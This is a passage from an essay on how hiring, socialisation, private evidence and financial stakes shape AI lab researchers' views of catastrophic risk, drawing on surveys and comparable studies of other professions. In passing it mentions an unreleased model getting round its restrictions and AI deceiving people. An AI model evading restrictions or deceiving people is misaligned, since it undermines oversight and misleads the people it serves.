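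The safety group was very small. Field's occupation percentages correspond exactly to 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, a total of 86 instead of 111. The safety researchers' nine averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and people seldom join a safety fellowship unless they are already worried. "Industry" meant any engineer or researcher in AI, so the survey has no separate estimate for frontier labs.

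The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They may have meant that the risks deserve attention but that public discussion exaggerates them, and it is hard to say whether such people count as concerned.

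A much larger survey appears to give a different picture of the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 complete responses from 92 countries. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and everyone had to answer in English. When asked what worried them most about AI, about 3 per cent named a threat to human existence and 4 per cent named alignment or control. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation each came up in roughly one answer in ten.

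The team compared this with an earlier survey by AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, which asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 to estimate the probability of various outcomes. Field reports that about 40 per cent of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic result. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

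Their objection is reasonable, but their own question also misses some people who worry about catastrophe. A researcher who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and is certain that AI already spreads misinformation, could honestly name misinformation as the greatest worry. So 3 per cent and 40 per cent can both be right. The choice between them matters a great deal in the odds model, in which the safety-minded company raised the odds of concern by a factor of 3.6. If 3 per cent of the pool counts as concerned, about 10 per cent of that company's staff would too, compared with 71 per cent if the figure for the pool is 40 per cent.

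Researchers in firms and universities differed very little in the 2024 survey. Those in firms more often agreed that the public worries too much about AI. Seven per cent of them named hype as their main worry and 9 per cent named jobs, compared with 4 and 7 per cent of university researchers. Forty-three per cent of industry researchers and 47 per cent of academics agreed that companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work. Answers differed more clearly by belief about artificial general intelligence than by employer. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable and 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

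O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as support for "distance lends enchantment", the idea that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. The interviews suggest the reverse, since the lab researchers were closer to the best models than the academics and were more confident. The two findings may concern different kinds of closeness. Someone who trains medical imaging models at a university knows AI well but may never have seen an unreleased frontier model. A lab researcher has seen several, and has a salary, and probably shares, that depend on further progress.

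Other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise also find academics doubtful about the labs' approach. Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The lab researchers interviewed answered a narrower question, about automating AI research, so the results are not directly comparable, but they fit the impression that insiders expect more from existing methods.

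Researchers differ from the public in their hopes for AI far more than researchers at firms differ from those at universities. In the 2024 survey, 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers saw no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. Both groups nevertheless chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the leading harms from a list.

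In a study published in 2025, Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public. They found that 41 per cent of the scientists expected both high risks and high benefits from AI, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Pew Research Center compared 1,013 experts with the American public and found the experts more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation. So being well informed about AI does not make someone either an optimist or a pessimist.

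### The people who did not answer

People invited to take any of these surveys decide whether to reply, and that choice multiplies the odds again. If concerned people are twice as likely as others to reply, a survey overstates their share by as much as doubled applications raised it in the odds model. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his survey. A general questionnaire about AI and society could have the opposite bias, since it might appeal most to academics who dislike talk of extinction.

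O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people invited. A sample of that size has a random error of less than two percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for differences between respondents and the other 96 per cent. If 9 per cent of respondents think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 0.4 to 96 per cent. The extremes are implausible, but even a large sample can't rule them out unless researchers also learn something about the people who didn't respond.

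Comparing companies makes this problem worse, because the multiplier may differ between them. Suppose that 30 per cent of staff at each of two companies are concerned. At one, where leaders talk openly about catastrophe, concerned staff are one and a half times as likely as others to answer a survey. At the other, they are only two thirds as likely, because they fear being identified. The survey would find 39 per cent concerned at the first company and 22 per cent at the second. That 17-point gap is as large as real sorting might plausibly produce, even though the two staffs hold identical views. Anonymity is even harder to protect in small teams. If a company has eight safety researchers and a survey records each person's team and length of service, their manager may be able to work out who gave which answer.

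Outsiders could solve part of the problem by surveying a random sample of each company's staff and following up with some of those who did not reply. If people who answered only after a follow-up resembled those who answered promptly, the bias would probably be small. Companies would have to hand over staff lists, and no frontier lab has allowed such a survey and published the results.

### Where the widest disagreement lies

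As far as anyone can tell, people disagree more about how dangerous AI is within companies than between them. In the petition data, the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI accounts for perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the variance, and their leaders' different positions could explain some of that. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the disagreement would still be between colleagues. The open conflicts between OpenAI's donors and its president, and between Meta's chief scientist and its chief executive, are consistent with this.

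Field's survey suggests that the sharpest division is between safety specialists and everyone else. About 19 per cent of the variance in whether respondents thought people overstated catastrophic risks lies between his three occupational groups, and nearly all of it comes from the seven safety researchers. Between academics and people in industry alone, the figure is about 1 per cent. Companies that employ different proportions of safety researchers would therefore differ somewhat even if they attracted people with the same views to each kind of job. If 90 per cent of safety researchers and 40 per cent of other staff were concerned about these risks, 47.5 per cent of staff would be concerned at a company with 15 per cent of its staff in safety, compared with 42.5 per cent at a company with 5 per cent.

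Researchers at labs and universities do seem to differ in how soon they expect AI to do its own research. If the interviews had split seven to none among lab researchers and four to five among academics, about a third of the variance would lie between the two groups, far more than between any two companies on any question so far. So few people took part that the figure for the whole profession could easily be half or double that. Lab researchers may therefore be fairly representative of AI researchers in how much they worry about catastrophe, but quite unrepresentative in when they expect the systems that could cause one.

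## Do people bring these views with them or acquire them at work?

There are four reasons lab researchers could be more confident than academics that AI will soon do its own research. They may have joined a lab because they already believed it. Colleagues and daily work may have changed their minds after they arrived (socialisation). They may have seen results that outsiders have not. Or their money or status may depend on the belief, whether or not they notice the influence. The same explanations apply when most of a company's staff fear a catastrophe, and more than one can be true of the same person.

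### What each explanation implies about the view

Suppose a hundred researchers read the published arguments about AI risk, found them convincing and went to work for the same company. The arguments may be excellent, but outsiders can read them too, and working together doesn't make the hundred researchers better informed. To learn anything from how many were convinced, an outsider would also need to know how many people read the same arguments and were not.

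Agreement that comes from socialisation is harder to value, because colleagues can persuade with reasons or with pressure. A recruit who drops an objection after a colleague points out a mistake in it has learned something. A recruit who stops raising the objection because it makes lunch awkward, and a year later no longer thinks about it, has not. Either way, the opinions are no longer independent, and a standard formula gives the cost of that. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average opinion is only as accurate as that of

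*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred colleagues are worth about five independent people, and so are a thousand.

Staff views deserve more weight when they rest on evidence that outsiders lack. A researcher who has watched an unreleased model get round its restrictions knows something that no survey of academics could uncover. But colleagues usually see the same evidence, and if a hundred of them watched one flawed test, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than one person's view, since any of them might have spotted the flaw.

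An employee with shares in a lab gains if AI becomes powerful and profitable, and loses if governments halt it. This is a reason to discount staff who say that progress will be fast and manageable, and to give more weight to those who say that their own product could kill people. Two things weaken that inference. A warning about danger also advertises how powerful the product is, as Bender and Hanna complain. And at a company that recruits on safety, taking catastrophe seriously can earn colleagues' respect, so staff may be risking less by giving such warnings than it appears.

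### Economics students and bankers

Researchers have tried hardest to separate selection from socialisation among economics students, who tend to behave more selfishly than other students in experiments. Their textbooks assume that people pursue their own interests, so the teaching might make them more selfish, but selfish people might also be drawn to economics. Laboratory games cannot easily settle this, because economics students may treat a game as a test and play the answer they learned in class.

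*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) used data on real donations. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked each student on the registration form whether they wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Over five semesters, 28,586 students made 96,783 of these decisions. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8 per cent of the time, and other students 68.7 per cent. Among first-semester students, who had not yet attended a lecture, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent, so most of the gap existed before any teaching.

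The gap later widened to 14 points, at the stage when students choose between economics and business. The business students account for the widening. Only 54 per cent of their decisions included a gift, compared with 66 per cent for the economists, who were still about 4 points behind everyone else, much as they had been at the start. Frey and Meier conclude that less generous students chose business, rather than that business courses made students less generous.

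A better design follows the same people over time. Girardi and three colleagues surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts at the start and end of a semester (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Some were taking intermediate microeconomics and the rest were taking nutrition. The survey included games for real money and questions about policy. The economics students arrived with a much more favourable opinion of markets, were slightly further to the right and were slightly less generous. Over the semester the two groups changed by similar amounts. The one possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to a highly restrictive statement about immigration.

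At least one study points to training as well as selection. In *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) analysed games played in 2010 by 218 students in Berlin, who each decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. First-term business students were about twice as likely as first-term social work students to keep everything, and final-term business students were three times as likely. The researchers conclude that selection and training contributed about equally. However, they compared different people at the two stages, so selfish students may simply have been more likely to finish the degree. They doubt this, because students' broader values hardly differed between the first and final terms. If they are right, training changed how students behaved in a particular kind of situation but hardly affected their values.

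In *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (2020), Gill, Heinz and colleagues followed students into jobs. In 2013, they had 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt play a trust game. One player could send up to €8 to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to send back. More than six years later, the researchers reached 86 per cent of the students and asked about their first permanent jobs. Those who had gone into finance had returned about 30 per cent less in the game than the others. Even among the third of students keenest to work in finance, those who got such jobs had returned half as much as those who ended up in other industries.

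The bankers were therefore less trustworthy before they became bankers, and employers did not screen out the least trustworthy. Whether banking changed them further is unknown, because they played the game only once.

These studies suggest that people who share an employer or a subject often resembled one another beforehand, and that a semester or a degree changes them less than critics of economics teaching suppose. Generosity is more like a personality trait than a belief about AI. Opinions about markets are closer to such a belief, and economics students already differed from others in those opinions when the course began. But lab researchers spend far more time with colleagues than students spend in microeconomics lectures, so work may change their beliefs more than a course would.

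### New auditors, teachers and shareholders

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, looked for both processes among 171 new auditors in eight of the largest American accounting firms. She assessed how closely each recruit's values matched the firm's and followed the recruits through their early careers. Recruits whose values matched on arrival adjusted faster, and those who went through the most vigorous socialisation fitted better than the others. Those with the closest match were more satisfied and stayed longer.

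Accounting firms are a good parallel for AI companies because their recruits share an occupation and differ mainly in employer. Chatman's results also support attrition more strongly than the oil company's personality tests did, possibly because she studied values rather than personality. But she did not assign socialisation at random. Recruits who already like a firm may seek out more of its training and its people, so some of the apparent effect of socialisation may be selection.

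An admission cut-off can separate the views people bring to a job from those they acquire there almost as well as random assignment. Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020), in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*, studied an American programme that sends graduates to teach in poor schools for two years. The programme scored its finalists and made offers to most of those above a line that neither applicants nor staff knew. Finalists just above the line resembled those just below it, but were 30 percentage points more likely to become teachers. If a view is 3 percentage points more common just above the line than just below it, teaching must have shifted that view by about 10 points (3 ÷ 0.30).

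From 19,332 completed surveys, Conn and her co-authors estimated that teaching made people about 10 points more likely to reject the claim that poor families value education less. It also made them 11 points more likely to think every child could get an excellent education, and 12 points less likely to support more charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. It didn't change their views on teachers' unions or performance pay. Only 21 per cent of the finalists completed the survey, and the method measures the effect only on people whose place depended on the selection cutoff. Still, the study is strong evidence that two years in a job can change opinions on contested questions.

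The design removes selection but doesn't separate the effect of evidence from that of socialisation. The recruits saw poor schools for themselves and also belonged to an organisation with a mission. A recruit to a frontier lab likewise encounters new models and new colleagues at the same time.

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018) tested whether a financial stake changes political views. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100, which they could trade each week. Compared with the control group, voters assigned assets were 4 to 5 points less likely to support parties sceptical of peace talks (36 per cent in the control group) and 4 to 6 points more likely to support parties that favoured talks (25 per cent).

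The effect was at least as strong among people whose holdings had ended before election day, and Jha and Shayo found signs of it a year later, so shareholders were probably not just voting to raise the price of their shares. They had followed financial news more closely and come to expect more economic benefit from peace. An AI researcher's shares could work in the same way, for example by leading the researcher to read more about what AI could do for medicine and form a sincere, well-informed opinion they would not otherwise have held. In Israel, $50 had almost as much effect as $100, but nobody knows how far the result extends to the tens of millions of dollars that some lab staff own.

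### What lab researchers say about themselves

All four explanations come up in Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews with 25 researchers. Participants at labs said that "deep believers" often join from academia, which is selection. Leaders also encouraged staff to discuss the dangers, a form of socialisation. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors rather than reviewers, and so have a reason to exaggerate.

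The best account of private evidence came from a former lab researcher, who credited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". This participant said that people inside the labs remember the arguments made two and four years earlier for why progress would stop, and that those arguments turned out to be false.

That is a better reason than a feeling of momentum, because outsiders can partly check a track record. But people remember their opponents' failed predictions more easily than their own. Academics can also list failed predictions, from decades of unmet promises about AI. One professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Each group may have learned a real lesson from a different set of mistakes. METR's test results since the interviews have supported the lab researchers on the narrower question of what models can do.

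Most current lab staff in Field's study saw a clear path to automated AI research, but the four former lab researchers held mixed views. If private evidence were the main cause of this difference, former staff should sound much like current staff, because they would still remember that evidence. The difference fits better with doubters leaving, or with conviction fading after people leave, as it did for Zarkesh, who recognised his biases only after leaving Anthropic. With only four former researchers, the difference could easily be chance.

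### Running the odds model backwards

The odds model earlier started with the pool of qualified researchers and worked out the mix of a company's staff. An outsider with a poll of the staff has to go the other way:

odds in the pool = odds among staff ÷ combined multiplier.

If 60 per cent of staff are concerned, the odds that a staff member is concerned are 60 to 40, or 1.5. At the safety-minded company in the earlier example, applying, hiring and staying together multiplied the odds by 3.6. Dividing 1.5 by 3.6 gives odds of 0.42, so 29 per cent of the pool would be concerned. The table repeats the calculation for other polls and multipliers, including 0.56, the multiplier for the company known for speed.

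| Combined multiplier | Pool if 20% of staff are concerned | Pool if 60% are | Pool if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 31% | 73% | 94% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 1.8 | 12% | 45% | 83% |
| 3.6 | 6% | 29% | 71% |

If a poll finds that 60 per cent of staff are concerned, the share of qualified people who are concerned could therefore be anywhere from below half to nearly three quarters. Until somebody estimates the multiplier, the poll is weak evidence of what qualified people think. A more extreme result would be stronger evidence. If 90 per cent of staff were concerned, most qualified people would be too, unless the multiplier were 9 or more.

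Comparing companies shows only the ratio between their multipliers. If the gap in the petition figures corresponds to shares of about 58 per cent at Anthropic and 42 per cent at OpenAI, Anthropic's multiplier is about 1.9 times OpenAI's, but the multipliers could be 1.9 and 1, or 7.6 and 4. The comparison therefore cannot show whether both companies draw their staff from people unusually excited or worried about AI.

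Polls at two companies give a useful range for the share of concerned researchers in the hiring pool only if one company attracts such researchers and the other repels them. Polls of 60 and 30 per cent would then put the pool's share between those figures. Asking qualified outsiders the same question is more direct. If 40 per cent of them were concerned, the multiplier for a company with 60 per cent would be 2.25.

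That calculation treats the whole difference between staff and outsiders as distortion, but some of it may come from what staff know. Suppose 29 per cent of the pool is concerned but sorting multiplies the odds of being concerned by only 1.8. About 43 per cent of recruits are then concerned, and the company can reach 60 per cent only if three in ten of the others change their minds after joining. If what they saw in unreleased models changed their minds, outsiders who corrected the poll back to 29 per cent would discard its most useful information.

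### Does selection discredit staff opinion?

A sceptic might dismiss lab staff's fears about AI because people who joined out of fear will naturally say they are afraid. The usual reply is that the origin of a belief does not show it to be false. Someone who joined Anthropic out of fear may have had good reasons to be afraid, and taking the job did not make those reasons stronger or weaker.

Both are right about different things. Selection makes the number of people who agree with a view weaker evidence for an outsider, but it doesn't affect the strength of their arguments. How much weaker depends on how likely the same poll result would be if the view were wrong.

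Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, then learns from a poll that 60 per cent of a company's staff think it is. At a company that recruits by stressing the dangers of AI, this result might have an 80 per cent chance of occurring if AI is dangerous and a 60 per cent chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the outsider should raise their estimate from 20 per cent to 25. At a company known for speed, the chances might be 40 and 10 per cent, and the outsider should raise their estimate to 50. These probabilities are invented, but they show why staff worry is stronger evidence of danger at a company that did not recruit for it.

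Defenders of lab staff also reply that academics select themselves. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, although most philosophers do not, and few people would treat a survey of the specialists as a neutral test of whether God exists. In AI, when deep believers move to labs, fewer of them remain in universities.

The size of this effect depends on how many people the labs have hired. Suppose half of 1,000 university researchers expect AI to automate research soon, and these believers are three times as likely as doubters to join a lab. If the labs hired 200 people, 150 would be believers. The labs would be 75 per cent believers and the universities 44 per cent, so a university survey would be much closer to the original half. If the labs hired 600, they would again be 75 per cent believers, but only 50 of the 400 people left at the universities would be, or 12.5 per cent, so the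 university survey would be further from the original half than a survey of the labs.

The labs have hired only a small fraction of all AI researchers, so a broad survey of academics should be less distorted than a poll of lab staff. But the labs have hired heavily among specialists in training very large language models, and few universities can afford the computing power for that work. In this field, the remaining academics may be less representative than lab staff. They also know less about the newest systems. Outsiders therefore have no neutral group of experts to ask what those systems can do.

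### When to treat staff as witnesses

These difficulties apply when staff serve as a sample of expert opinion, but they matter much less when someone reports a fact. For example, Jan Leike said that OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power. The value of his statement depends on whether he was in a position to know, whether he was honest and whether anyone could contradict him. If he was a good witness, his account alone can be enough, regardless of what share of AI researchers agree with him or why he joined OpenAI.

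Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is an opinion. He has seen things that outsiders have not, but no observation inside Anthropic directly reveals that number. His colleagues' agreement supports the estimate only to the extent that they reached similar ones independently, so it matters whether they joined or were hired partly because they already held such views.

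Many staff statements mix special knowledge with preferences. *Pacing the Frontier* combined a warning about automated research with a request for an international effort to pace it. Staff have special knowledge of how much of the work their models already do, but not of diplomacy, so on that point a thousand signatures show only what one group wants.

Witnesses have biases too. Someone who expects AI to deceive people may describe a bug as deception, and someone who expects no trouble may not look at the logs. The remedy, as in court, is to ask for details and compare accounts from people with different loyalties. If a worried safety researcher and an optimistic product manager describe an incident the same way, their disagreement about the future makes the description more credible.

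Confidentiality often prevents staff from revealing what they have seen, so outsiders may hear only that it alarmed them. In that case, a sudden rise in worry is better evidence that work changed people's views than a constant level of worry, which selection explains more easily. The rise has to occur among the same people, though, because at a company that doubles its staff in a year, new hires alone can change the average a good deal.

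### Asking the same people three times

A study could separate the explanations by surveying the same researchers about AI before they joined a company, while they worked there and after they left, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined because of the view | Already differ from people who never apply | Little change | Little change |
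| Socialisation | No difference | Drift towards the view of their own team | Drift back |
| Private evidence | No difference | Change on seeing new models, whatever their team thinks | Keep the view, and outsiders move towards it once the models are public |
| Money or status | No difference | Change as the stake grows | Change once the stake is gone |

The researchers would need a comparison group, since everyone's opinion of AI changes with the news. The best would be applicants who narrowly missed an offer, as in the study of teachers. Suppose 45 per cent of both groups were concerned when they applied, and two years later the figures were 60 per cent among those who joined and 52 per cent among those who did not. The 7-point rise among those who did not join would be due to outside events, and the other 8 points among those who joined would be the effect of working at the company. If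 a fifth to a quarter of people changed their answer between surveys, about 500 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. The frontier labs hire enough people for such a study.

The third survey is the hardest to interpret, because people who leave are not typical of staff. The researchers would have to compare each person's answers with their earlier ones, and ask about company shares, since many former employees still hold them. They should also measure more than stated opinions. *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (Conversable Economist, 2024) recommends judging selfishness by actions instead of words, and an AI researcher's willingness to bet on a forecast would be a similar test.

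The research could start without any company's cooperation. Conference organisers and fellowship programmes could survey newcomers to the field now and contact them again after they have started work, as Gill's team did with the Frankfurt students. Only the comparison with narrowly rejected applicants would need a lab's hiring records. Asking current staff to recall what they thought before they joined would be much cheaper, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were.
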